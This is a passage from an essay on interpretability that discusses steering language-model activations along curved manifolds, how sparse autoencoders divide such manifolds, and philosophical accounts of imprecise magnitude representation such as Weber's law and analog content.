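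Gupta and colleagues tested this by steering at layer 2, at the weekday itself. The output now changed in seven steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. In Llama, activations in later layers were 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the curve between days as at the days themselves, compared with 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. The steps sharpened from layer to layer, and a weaker version of the pattern remained when the researchers excluded day names from the output.

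The steps show that smooth outputs at layer 28 are a poor guide to how the model treats the same path in earlier layers. The network may still use the order of the days. No day lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a network that uses the order could reasonably jump from one to the next.

The loop at layer 28 may also come too late to explain the calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama combines the day and the number by ordinary addition at layer 18, and that the answers form a circle only at layers 22 to 25.

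Two further experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues avoid some of these problems. In one, they assigned ordinary nouns to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave Llama 2,048 words from a random walk across it. They could then steer the model's predictions along a row or column without leaving it. The researchers made up the grid, so Llama can't have learned these positions during training. However, they also supplied the grid's coordinates when they fitted the surface.

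The other experiment used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position is continuous, so there are real values between any two points. The correlation between distances along the two curves was 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. These correlations are weak evidence about behaviour, however, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position. The decoded images are better evidence. They showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when activations were moved along the curve, but the car became blurred or hard to place when they were moved in a straight line.

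### Leaving the curve

The disorder on straight paths fits the idea that activations need to stay on the curve, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. For curved steering, Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the part of the activation in a 64-dimensional subspace. For straight steering, they replaced the entire activation, which also removed information about the particular prompt. Steering along a straight path inside the same subspace would show how much of the disorder comes from leaving the curve.

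The effect of moving an activation off the ring also depends on the direction. When Engels and colleagues moved activations towards or away from the centre of the circle, the angle still determined the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that the low-sensitivity region around each day extends inwards and outwards along the radius. An activation can therefore leave the ring without disrupting the output, as long as it stays in the right day's wedge. This makes sense if the full shape is a cone on which distance from the centre represents strength.

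*Shape Happens* (2025), an earlier version of the study of dates by Tiblias and colleagues, added noise to activations, which reduced accuracy from 81 to 45 per cent. This test is less precise because noise moves activations along the manifold as well as off it. Some of the errors may therefore come from activations that landed on the wrong date.

### The Manifold Probe and release dates

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fits a curve in a different way and steers with it much further from the output. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year in which a film came out. The Manifold Probe also has to choose its target. It looks for a smooth function *f* of the year that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can predict well, by minimising

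Σ(*f*(*z*ᵢ) − *w* · *x*ᵢ − *b*)² + penalties for large weights and for functions that bend sharply

where *x*ᵢ is the activation for one work and *z*ᵢ is its release date. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise a constant would give a perfect but useless fit. The probe then looks for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, a regression finds the direction *u* in which the activations change with each function, and the curve is

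*φ*(*z*) = *u*₁*f*₁(*z*) + *u*₂*f*₂(*z*) + …

Modell applied this to Llama 2-7b with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, fitting on half and testing on the rest. The first function was almost the year. Combinations of the first five roughly separated the decades, so the activations contain more about dates than a single probe for the year would reveal.

For the steering experiment, Modell prompted the model for the release dates of 1,400 works from the test half, 200 from each decade. At each of the 32 layers, Modell added the curve's vector for each of 70 target years to the activation at the end of the title, and measured how often the model answered within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. It became much less effective after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20. The model was about as likely to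 answer with a year as it was without steering, except when the target was in the 1950s.

Steering worked in these earlier layers, so the results don't depend on the activation being close to the output. The probe had not been fitted on these works, though its fitting data covered the whole period and so included the target years. But Modell added each vector at 100 times its fitted size, so the steered activations were probably very different from natural ones.

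### Whether later steps use the new value

Strong steering can produce the right output in an unnatural way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests a common steering method on two tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in one model and translating into Spanish in another. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural change in activation. Copying in the natural activation at the steered layer alone had less than 2 per cent of the effect of copying it in at that layer and every later one.

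Shih and colleagues propose that an edit changes a represented value only if a later step uses the new value in the right way. They trained a language model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited the activation for the current state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent after equally complex edits in random subspaces. When they kept the edited state but changed the move, the next state usually changed to match.

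Weekday arithmetic allows a similar test, because the right answer depends on both the starting day and the number of days added. Engels and colleagues edited the starting day in questions that added different numbers of days, and the answers shifted towards the correct new sums. When Gupta and colleagues steered the starting day along the curve in any layer up to about the 14th, the model gave the right answer for the new day roughly 70 per cent of the time. These results are better evidence that the model uses the edited day than results from steering at the answer, where the addition is already done. A similar test for release dates could move a song's date to 1980 and ask how old the song was in 2000.

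### Values left out of the fit

In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to some values and then tested it on others, which none of these language-model experiments did. They used image generators from the FLUX.1 family. They described each ordered change in five stages, such as preteen, teenage, young adult, middle-aged and elderly, and fitted a curve to the activations. The middle stages lay well off the straight line between the first and last. When the researchers left the later stages out of the fit and extended the curve, steering along it produced images much closer to the missing stages than straight-line steering did.

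This is the best evidence here that a curve can predict something about values the researchers didn't use to draw it. But the curve still depended on an order they supplied, and they tested it on pictures rather than a calculation.

A similar test for language models would be easy. Wurgaft and colleagues have averages for every age from 10 to 100, so they could fit the curve to the even ages and steer to the odd ones. Success would show that the points are regular enough to predict the missing ones. It wouldn't rule out atomism, because the odd ages appeared in the model's training data and the model could have learned each of them separately. An age that almost never occurs in texts, such as 143, would be a harder test for the atomist. If researchers extended the curve to 143 and the model correctly added five years when steered there, the result would be hard to explain by a response learned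 for that age alone.

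## How sparse autoencoders divide a continuous manifold, and whether the division is arbitrary

Researchers who steer along a curve treat it as one object. An SAE trained on the same activations splits the curve into pieces, because each latent has only one direction. If the curve is continuous, it isn't obvious that anything in the network determines where each piece begins and ends.

### Covering a circle with latents

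Suppose activations can fall anywhere on a circle of radius 1, not only at seven points. An SAE has *N* latents for this circle, with directions evenly spaced around it, and only one latent can be active at a time. The best reconstruction then uses the latent whose direction is nearest. If the activation is at an angle φ from that direction, the best strength is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. No activation is more than π/*N* from the nearest direction, and averaging over that range gives a mean squared error of

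1/2 − *N* sin(2π/*N*) / (4π)

The error is about 0.064 with 7 latents, 0.017 with 14 and 0.004 with 28. Each doubling cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but it never reaches zero, so adding another latent always reduces it a little.

If two neighbouring latents can be active at once, three latents are enough to reconstruct the whole circle exactly, because every point lies between two of the three directions. More latents can't reduce the error, but they do reduce the L1 penalty that many SAEs place on the total strength of the active latents. A point on a latent's direction needs a total strength of 1. With *N* latents, a point halfway between two neighbours needs 1/cos(π/*N*), which is 2 for three latents and 1.11 for seven. The average around the circle is 1.65 for three latents, 1.07 for seven and 1.02 for fourteen.

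So both objectives reward finer division, and neither gives a non-arbitrary number of latents. They don't determine the latents' directions either, since rotating the whole set by ten degrees leaves every average the same.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Researchers first noticed the effect of dictionary size in contents that don't obviously lie on a curve. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on their one-layer model. The smallest had one latent for base64 text, the next had three, and the largest had many more. They called this effect feature splitting.

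The narrower latents also differed in their effects. One latent was active on "the" in mathematical writing and made general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely instead. The splits didn't form a neat tree, because latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

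Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries represent the same features more coarsely. This can't be right for a continuous circle, because an unlimited dictionary could always include more directions. They acknowledged that some manifolds have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features, and suggested that this might be why their latents kept splitting. In that case, there may be no correct number of features.

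Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and tested how well one, two or three latents could pick out the words that begin with a given letter. For the letter L in one SAE, two latents did much better than one, because one was active on "l" and the other on "L". Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer latents active on each token. The researchers don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify.

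They were more worried about a related effect, which they called absorption. One latent seemed to be active on words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". Instead, a latent specific to the word "short" carried the information about its first letter. Removing this latent strongly affected the model's answer about that letter, but when the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect.

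Absorption happens because every instance of "short" starts with S, so one latent can represent both the word and its first letter. Jin and colleagues prove that the usual objectives favour this. If an activation has two perpendicular components, each of strength 1, two separate latents need a total strength of 2, while one latent that points halfway between them needs only 1.41. The merged latent also counts as only one active latent. The usual objectives score each token separately, so they don't penalize an SAE for representing S differently in "short" and "sand".

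The same reasoning applies to determinables. Every text that mentions Tuesday mentions a day of the week. Suppose a network used one direction for "some day of the week" with all seven days, and further directions for the particular days. An SAE could activate fewer latents by adding the shared direction to each of its seven weekday latents and having no separate latent for it. The training objective would therefore favour a dictionary with a latent for each day but none for "day of the week", even if the network represented the determinable separately, so finding such a dictionary is poor evidence against the dimension view.

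### Whether curves use up the dictionary

If more latents always help on a curve, an SAE might spend most of its dictionary on a few common curves and miss rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a budgeting problem. Feature *i* occurs in a fraction *p*ᵢ of activations, and an SAE that gives it *n*ᵢ latents has a loss of *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) on it. Training then amounts to dividing a fixed number of latents so as to minimise

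Σ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ)

A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent, so if all features were like this, *N* latents would cover the *N* most common ones. But a thousandth latent on a manifold might reduce the total loss more than the first latent for a rare feature.

In Michaud and colleagues' model, the number of features an SAE finds depends on two exponents, α and β. They assume that the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with *n* latents is proportional to *n*^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for instance, an SAE with a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a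 manifold and all the others were either present or absent. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs behave this way. On artificial data shaped like hollow spheres, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off, and β was about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they measured how quickly latent frequencies fall off in two Gemma Scope SAEs. They found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 and took these to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, which would be a bad sign. But in their own formula the slope is −(1+α), so α would be negative, which would be a good sign. Either way, the estimate assumes that each latent corresponds to one feature, which would not be true if the latents were tiling a manifold.

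Michaud and colleagues got their most reassuring result from data that varied in length as well as direction. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. They think the latents were just acting as axes, with one latent for each end of each axis. Real manifolds probably vary in length too, like the cone-shaped set of weekday activations in GPT-2.

Geometry plausibly explains this result. In the SAEs that Michaud and colleagues tested, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a cut-off. In a plane, the latent is therefore active on one side of a straight line. The line can cut an arbitrarily narrow arc from one circle, but it will cut a much wider arc from a larger circle and may miss a smaller one. A latent therefore can't cover the same narrow range of directions at every activation length. SAEs that keep only the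 few strongest latents don't have this limitation, because an activation's length doesn't change which latent's direction has the largest dot product with it. Michaud and colleagues didn't test that kind, so their result may not apply to it.

They also looked for signs of crowding in real networks. If many latents shared one low-dimensional manifold, each should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they checked, those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens. Close neighbours were more common in SAEs for the image model Inception-v1, though these may be duplicates.

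This check can detect only very fine divisions. On a flat circle, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.62 if there are seven latents and 0.90 if there are fourteen, and the similarity exceeds 0.97 only with 26 or more. The Gemma result is good evidence against hundreds of latents on one simple curve, but an SAE could have ten latents on each of a thousand curves and still pass this check.

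### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs divide manifolds in practice. They distinguish three possibilities:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold, and the same latents are active everywhere on it, like a set of coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own patch of the manifold, and latents for different patches are rarely active together.
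- **Dilution:** several overlapping latents are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold, so the manifold uses many more latents than it has dimensions.

By their definition, a manifold is captured only if the number of latents used is no more than the number of dimensions in the flat space that contains it, two for a circle. This limit is slightly too strict, because latents can't have negative strengths. Two latents can only reconstruct points that lie between their directions, so a circle around the origin needs at least three.

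Bhalla and colleagues first used artificial data, so they knew which manifolds it contained. They made six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed the resulting 48 manifolds at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

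Capture was best when about four latents could be active. With fewer, the SAE split the manifolds among latents that it also used for other manifolds. With many more, it spread each manifold over redundant latents. The manifolds and the data were the same every time, so changing this one setting was enough to change how the SAE divided the manifolds.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The standard type has an L1 penalty. JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each latent. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across many tokens. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so the first latents must give a reasonable reconstruction alone. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the researchers analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

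For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of what was left. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents needed for capture. Individual latents covered limited, overlapping stretches of the manifold, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime. In Goodfire's example, one end of the temperature manifold activates a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and the other end activates one for extreme heat.

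### Finding the latents that belong together

If an SAE spreads a curve over many latents, researchers need a way to identify them. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that grouping by direction is unreliable, because latents that capture the same manifold may be almost perpendicular, and latents for distant parts of a curve may have little in common.

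They instead used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records whether each latent is active (*s* = 1) or inactive (*s* = −1), and gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

Here *h*ᵢ reflects how often latent *i* is active. After accounting for the other latents, the coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if latents *i* and *j* tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture should give positive couplings within a group, shattering should give negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture. A standard algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

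Negative couplings are reasonable evidence that latents belong together. W. E. Johnson grouped red and green under one determinable partly because they exclude each other, and latents for Monday and Thursday should exclude each other in most short texts for the same reason. But the SAE can also cause exclusion, because a latent that absorbs another's direction makes the other inactive.

The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is, but similarity of direction did not. The test was very small, and Engels and colleagues' success with weekdays suggests that direction is sometimes good enough. The Ising method also found groups without labels, including groups for temperature, colour and political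 bias, and one nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

### Decades and final digits

The years manifold raises a harder problem, because most of the SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the final digit of the year. A latent for the 1980s covers a single stretch of years, but a latent for years ending in 7 is active for 1967, 1977 and 1987 and not for the years in between. Cutting the sequence of years into stretches couldn't produce the second kind.

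On one interpretation, the SAE divides two determinables, the decade and the position within the decade. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years as a helix. If each turn of the helix took ten years, the digit latents would divide the angle and the decade latents the height. In Funkhouser's terms, these would be two determination dimensions of a year, as hue and brightness are of a colour.

Ten latents for decades and ten for digits, with two active at a time, can identify every year in a century. One latent per year would take a hundred, but only one would need to be active. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the same trade-off for coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might have six latents and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, one for each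 combination, such as "blue square", because it then needs only one active latent for each coloured shape. Similarly, a larger SAE might replace the decade and digit latents with latents for single years, even if the network had not changed.

The digit latents may have nothing to do with time. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7", and the researchers took their activations from the last token. A latent that seems to represent a position in the decade might just be active on the token "7". Researchers could test this by checking whether the latent is also active on the "7" in "room 1987", and whether it is still active when a text writes the year in words or Roman numerals. If it is active on any final 7, the determinable it divides is the written digit.

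The plot of latents against years can't settle this, because the texts differed only in the year. Any latent whose activity changed across them would look like part of a division of years, whatever it was responding to.

### What moves the boundaries

The case for calling the divisions arbitrary is that researchers can change them without changing the network. Making the dictionary larger splits latents, and Chanin and colleagues found that allowing fewer latents to be active does too. The type of SAE also affects the divisions. When Bhalla and colleagues coloured points around the weekday loop by the most active latent, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it with straight boundaries.

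Jin and colleagues made a more targeted change to the objective, adding a penalty on pairs of latents with similar directions to discourage spreading one concept over both. In Gemma-2-2B, this reduced splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse. The old and new dictionaries therefore describe the activations about equally well, so we can't use reconstruction to decide which division is right. The penalty would also affect how a curve is divided. On the idealised weekday circle, latents for neighbouring days point in fairly similar directions, so the penalty would apply to them as if they were partly redundant.

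Even the random seed affects which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, varying just the seed, and found that only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between runs. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than those with an L1 penalty. The researchers concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition, not a list of the features the model really uses.

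In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and got a less bleak result. A latent in one SAE had a match in another about 75 per cent of the time. Many latents recurred in almost every SAE, a smaller number recurred in almost none, and few were in between. The unstable latents were active less often and had much less effect on the model's predictions. Language models described 39 per cent of them in terms of word fragments, compared with 11 per cent of the stable ones.

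The subspace spanned by the unstable latents recurred, even though the individual latents didn't. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different SAEs often find the same region of activation space and divide it differently. We would expect this if the latents were dividing manifolds, and Bhalla and colleagues explain the instability of SAEs in the same way. But the unstable latents effectively spanned about 60 per cent of the dimensions of activation space, far more than a single curve would need, so we can infer little from the result about how SAEs divide any particular curve.

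These comparisons can also miss differences in how SAEs divide a curve. Gerasimov and colleagues counted two latents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Suppose two SAEs each place seven evenly spaced latents on a flat circle, and one set is rotated by half a gap, so that its latents point exactly at the other's boundaries. Every latent would be within 26 degrees of one in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. All seven would count as stable, although the boundaries had moved as far as they could. The same would happen with any even division into four or more latents.

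A high match rate therefore doesn't show that boundaries stay in place, and rotated divisions of simple circles can't explain why so many latents fail to match. To test whether the boundaries on a curve are stable, researchers would have to compare where along the curve each latent becomes active.

### Divisions that are not arbitrary

Some divisions seem to follow real boundaries in the model. The latents for character counts in Haiku covered similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, which would be surprising if the boundaries could fall anywhere. But the dictionaries were trained with the same objective on the same model's activations, which could produce the same division each time even if the model itself had no boundaries.

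If weekday activations fall only at seven points on a circle, seven latents that point directly at them give no error and a total strength of 1 for each day. An eighth latent can't improve on that. Because there are only seven values, the objectives favor a specific number of latents here, which they don't for a continuous circle. Activations for the same day vary somewhat, so a large enough dictionary might still split Tuesday by context, but the boundaries between days would remain.

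Splitting can also follow real subkinds. Two of Bricken and colleagues' three base64 latents mainly separate letters from digits. In the model's input, neighbouring digits usually form one token, so after a single digit the next token is unlikely to be another digit. The split therefore corresponds to a difference that affects the model's predictions.

Larger dictionaries also capture information that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others made it worse until the researchers removed the similar latents already there. Only the second group could be redivisions of the same content. Leask and colleagues still think the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and they are unsure whether networks have a unique set of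 basic units.

Bhalla and colleagues found that the shape of a manifold was much more consistent across SAEs than individual latents were. They selected SAEs that reconstruct activations well, and any such SAE has to preserve most of the shape, so this result is not strong evidence that the manifold is real but its division is not. The comparison does show that SAEs can divide the same shape in quite different ways.

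A better way to test whether a boundary is arbitrary is to check if later layers treat activations on either side of it differently. By this test, the boundaries between weekdays are not arbitrary, since Gupta and colleagues found that Llama's output changed in seven steps as they moved an activation around the loop. A boundary at 55 characters probably is arbitrary, because the attention heads that compare the character count with the line width work the same way all along the curve. Whether a boundary matters can also depend on the task. The one between March and April, for example, doesn't matter for a question about the season.

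An arbitrary boundary doesn't make a latent's content false. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers have their marks in different places, and nothing special happens to the air at 21 °C or 70 °F, but both thermometers can be accurate. Similarly, one SAE might have a latent for lines of 35 to 55 characters and another might have one for 40 to 60. Both latents would be active on a line of 50 characters, and both would carry correct information. Either latent would be misleading if it were often active on lines of 90 characters. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the first SAE that the network treats 55 characters differently from 56, just as it would be to conclude from a thermometer's marks that temperature changes in one-degree steps.

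## How precise the content of a single point is

The content of an activation can be less exact than its position in activation space. Suppose an activation in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies nearest to the point for 42 on the character-count curve. It might represent that the line has exactly 42 characters, that it has between 37 and 47, or that it probably has about 42. Philosophers and psychologists similarly disagree about what people represent when they estimate the size of a flock of birds at a glance, and most of their arguments apply to networks too.

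### Four kinds of imprecision

People use the word "imprecise" for four different things. One is noise in the vehicle, as when someone steps on old bathroom scales five times and the needle stops in a slightly different place each time. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, point out that brains are noisy in this way, since showing an animal the same thing repeatedly produces a cloud of points in the space of neural activity, not a single point. A language model normally computes the same activation each time it reads the same text, so "noise" in a model is usually variation between different texts, such as all those with 42 characters in the line so far.

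A digital scale that displays weight in steps of half a kilogram shows 70.0 for anyone between 69.75 and 70.25 kilograms, even if it has no noise. Maley's definition of analog representation allows for this limited resolution.

Content is separate from noise and resolution, which concern how the scales respond to weight. If a nurse writes "70 to 75 kilograms" on a card, the content covers a range, even though the writing doesn't fluctuate and the nurse may know the exact weight. The card is accurate if the person weighs 74.9 kilograms but not if they weigh 75.1.

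If the nurse writes "about 70 kilograms" instead, the content is vague. The card is clearly accurate for someone who weighs 70.2 kilograms and clearly inaccurate for someone who weighs 90, but someone who weighs 73 is a borderline case. Two people who know that the weight is 73 kilograms could still disagree about whether the card is accurate.

Given the resolution of the digital scales, "70.0" can reasonably be interpreted as "between 69.75 and 70.25". It might also mean exactly 70.0, in which case the display is usually slightly wrong.

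### Weber's law

Psychologists have studied imprecision closely in the number sense, the ability of people and many animals to estimate how many things there are without counting. Except for very small numbers, it follows Weber's law, so pairs of numbers with the same ratio are equally easy to tell apart. On the usual model, estimates of a number *n* vary from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of *wn*. The constant *w*, called the Weber fraction, is smaller for people and animals with a sharper number sense. If two estimates vary independently, the probability of correctly judging that *b* is greater than *a* is

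Φ((*b* − *a*) / (*w*√(*a*² + *b*²)))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, this gives 99 per cent for 10 and 20 dots, and the same for 20 and 40. It gives 74 per cent for 5 and 6, 66 per cent for 8 and 9, and 55 per cent for 28 and 29.

The probability falls smoothly and reaches 50 per cent only when the two numbers are equal. Halberda (2016), in *Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation*, thinks many researchers have missed this and write as if people could not distinguish eight from nine at all. The law predicts that people will do slightly better than chance on even the hardest comparisons.

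The data mostly support Halberda. More than 10,000 people aged 10 to 85 judged which of two briefly shown sets of dots was larger, and their accuracy declined smoothly as the ratio went from 2:1 to 8:7. A pigeon in a 1965 experiment was still right about 70 per cent of the time when telling 45 from 50. Some children's accuracy has dropped to chance on hard comparisons, which Halberda attributes to their giving up.

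### Exact magnitudes that people can't recognise

Peacocke holds that people perceive particular magnitudes. An expert may know by eye that an edge is about 10 centimetres long. On his account, the expert sees the edge as having a certain length and can also identify that length in centimetres. Other people can see the same length without being able to give it in any unit.

People can therefore perceive a magnitude without recognising it. If two posts of the same height stand at opposite sides of your view, you may see the height of each without seeing that the heights are the same. Peacocke bases his recognisability condition on this difference. It says that a perception has analog content if you can't recognise the magnitude just by looking, as with the 29 strokes.

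It is hard to say which exact magnitude a noisy perception represents. Suppose a 40-inch line produces the brain response that a 39-inch line usually produces. If the content is the length that caused the response this time, the person correctly sees 40 inches, but then noise could never make anyone misperceive a length. If the content is the length that usually causes the response, the person sees 39 inches, and nearly every perception of length is slightly wrong. Peacocke mentions in passing that people may perceive a "magnitude in a range", which would avoid the difficulty but make the content less exact.

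Beck raises a different objection, which is that recognisability comes in degrees. People shown seven strokes can sometimes tell the number just by looking, less reliably than with six strokes and more reliably than with eight. To decide whether they recognise seven, we would have to choose how often they must be right, and 75 per cent is no less arbitrary than 85. Psychologists make the same kind of choice when they measure a "just noticeable difference", for instance by finding the difference that people detect on 75 per cent of trials. (In 2012 Beck had written that magnitudes become indiscriminable when their ratio is too close to one, a claim that Halberda criticised.)

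Beck therefore proposes looking at how recognisability changes with magnitude. The content is analog if recognisability changes gradually, and digital if it stays the same or changes suddenly, as with the consonants "d" and "t". These consonants differ in the delay between the release of the tongue and the start of the voice. People easily notice a small change in this delay if it turns one consonant into the other, but they often miss a change of the same size that doesn't. On the revised account, the perception of seven strokes is simply analog, because recognition gets gradually harder above three.

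Beck admits that gradualness also comes in degrees, but argues that the patterns found in human perception fall into natural clusters. This is a good reply for perception, but networks could have other patterns. If Haiku's estimates of the character count were equally noisy at every count, their content would qualify as digital, like the content of the evenly spaced weekday circle, even though the model could hardly tell any count from the next.

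The criterion works better for the weekdays in Llama, where the steps that Gupta and colleagues found resemble the change from "d" to "t".

### Exact estimates with a signal of uncertainty

Halberda agrees that estimates are exact, but adds that the mind also represents how reliable they are. In Halberda's example, if you close your eyes a few metres from a wall and walk slowly towards it with your hands out, you become less and less sure how far away it is. The brain's representation of position probably becomes more diffuse, as it does in rats that run around a familiar space in the dark. But you still expect to touch the wall at one particular moment, rather than sink gradually into it, even though you don't know when that moment will come.

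Halberda concludes that a diffuse pattern of brain activity signals both an estimate of a single position and, through the pattern's width, how uncertain that estimate is. Halberda thinks the same is true of number, duration and other magnitudes. The width doesn't determine how finely the content divides the magnitude, which Halberda treats as a separate, open question.

The exercise is good evidence that people don't represent their bodies as spread out in space. It is weaker evidence about the content of the distance estimate, because people know from other sources that bodies have definite positions. It also doesn't count against the view that the content is a set of probabilities, because someone can assign probabilities to different positions and still assume that exactly one is correct.

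If the probabilities form a bell curve, the two views are hard to tell apart, because a centre and a width describe a bell curve completely. They differ more when there are two separate possibilities, as with the piano lesson that might be on either Monday or Thursday, because a set of probabilities can express this and an estimate of one day with a measure of uncertainty can't.

### Ranges, probabilities and "13ish"

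Beck suggests two ways to describe inexact perceptual content, both based on an idea in Peacocke's earlier work. The content could be a set of possible scenes, and the perception would be accurate if any of them matched the world. The set might include scenes with five to nine strokes when there are seven, and 20 to 34 when there are 27. The range widens as the number grows, as we would expect from Weber's law.

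Alternatively, each scene could have a probability, with a sharp peak at seven strokes in one case and a lower, broader peak at 27 in the other. These probabilities might be part of the content, or they might describe how confidently the person accepts each scene. Beck doubts that perceptual experience assigns probabilities at all.

Sam Clarke and Jacob Beck proposed that the number sense might represent intervals or probabilities. Lyons (2021), in *Contents of the approximate number system*, argues that its contents are "genuinely approximate". In their reply to critics, *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, Clarke and Beck report that Lyons has in mind contents such as "13ish". They say they don't know what this means if it isn't an interval or a set of probabilities.

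The content "13ish" might be vague. An interval from 11 to 15 includes 15 and excludes 16. A set of probabilities has no such sharp edges, but it still gives 16 a definite probability. If "13ish" is vague, 16 might be a borderline case, and learning that the number was exactly 16 wouldn't settle whether "13ish" was accurate. Uncertainty, by contrast, would disappear once one knew the exact number.

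Clarke and Beck also argue that inexact content can't explain all the errors people make. Suppose that ten dots always led someone to represent "8 to 12", or a bell curve with its peak at ten. That person could then give the right answer every time by reporting the middle of the range or the peak. People can't do this reliably, so some of the imprecision must lie outside the content. For example, the range might shift from "8 to 12" to "7 to 11" between one occasion and the next. Noise of this kind can therefore occur together with inexact content, and we can't infer the size of one by measuring the other.

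### Numbers or pure magnitudes

How precise a content is also depends on the kind of quantity it concerns. Tyler Burge proposed in 2010 that the number sense represents pure magnitudes. The ancient Greeks introduced these to deal with ratios that whole numbers can't express, such as the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side. A pure magnitude can stand in ratios to others without being specifically a length, a weight or a number. In *The number sense represents (rational) numbers*, Clarke and Beck (2021) argue that the number sense represents numbers, including fractions such as 3.5 but not irrational numbers such as √2.

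An estimate of "about eight" can be about number even though it is imprecise, just as someone who says that a town is "about 20 miles away" is still talking about distance. Some critics think the imprecision rules this out. Rafael Núñez, for instance, wrote in 2017 that grasping the number eight requires treating it as categorically different from seven, not merely as likely to be different.

Clarke and Beck's main argument against Burge is that number depends on what one counts. The same group in a restaurant is one party, four couples and eight people, but its weight is the same however one counts it. The number sense is sensitive to what is counted. In one experiment, people estimated the number of circles in displays of 12, 24 or 48, where thin lines joined some of the circles in pairs. The lines affected the estimates even though the researchers had told people to ignore them, apparently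 because the number sense tends to count each connected pair as one object. Clarke and Beck also object that pure magnitudes are too fine-grained, since there is no evidence that the number sense distinguishes the ratios for which the Greeks needed them.

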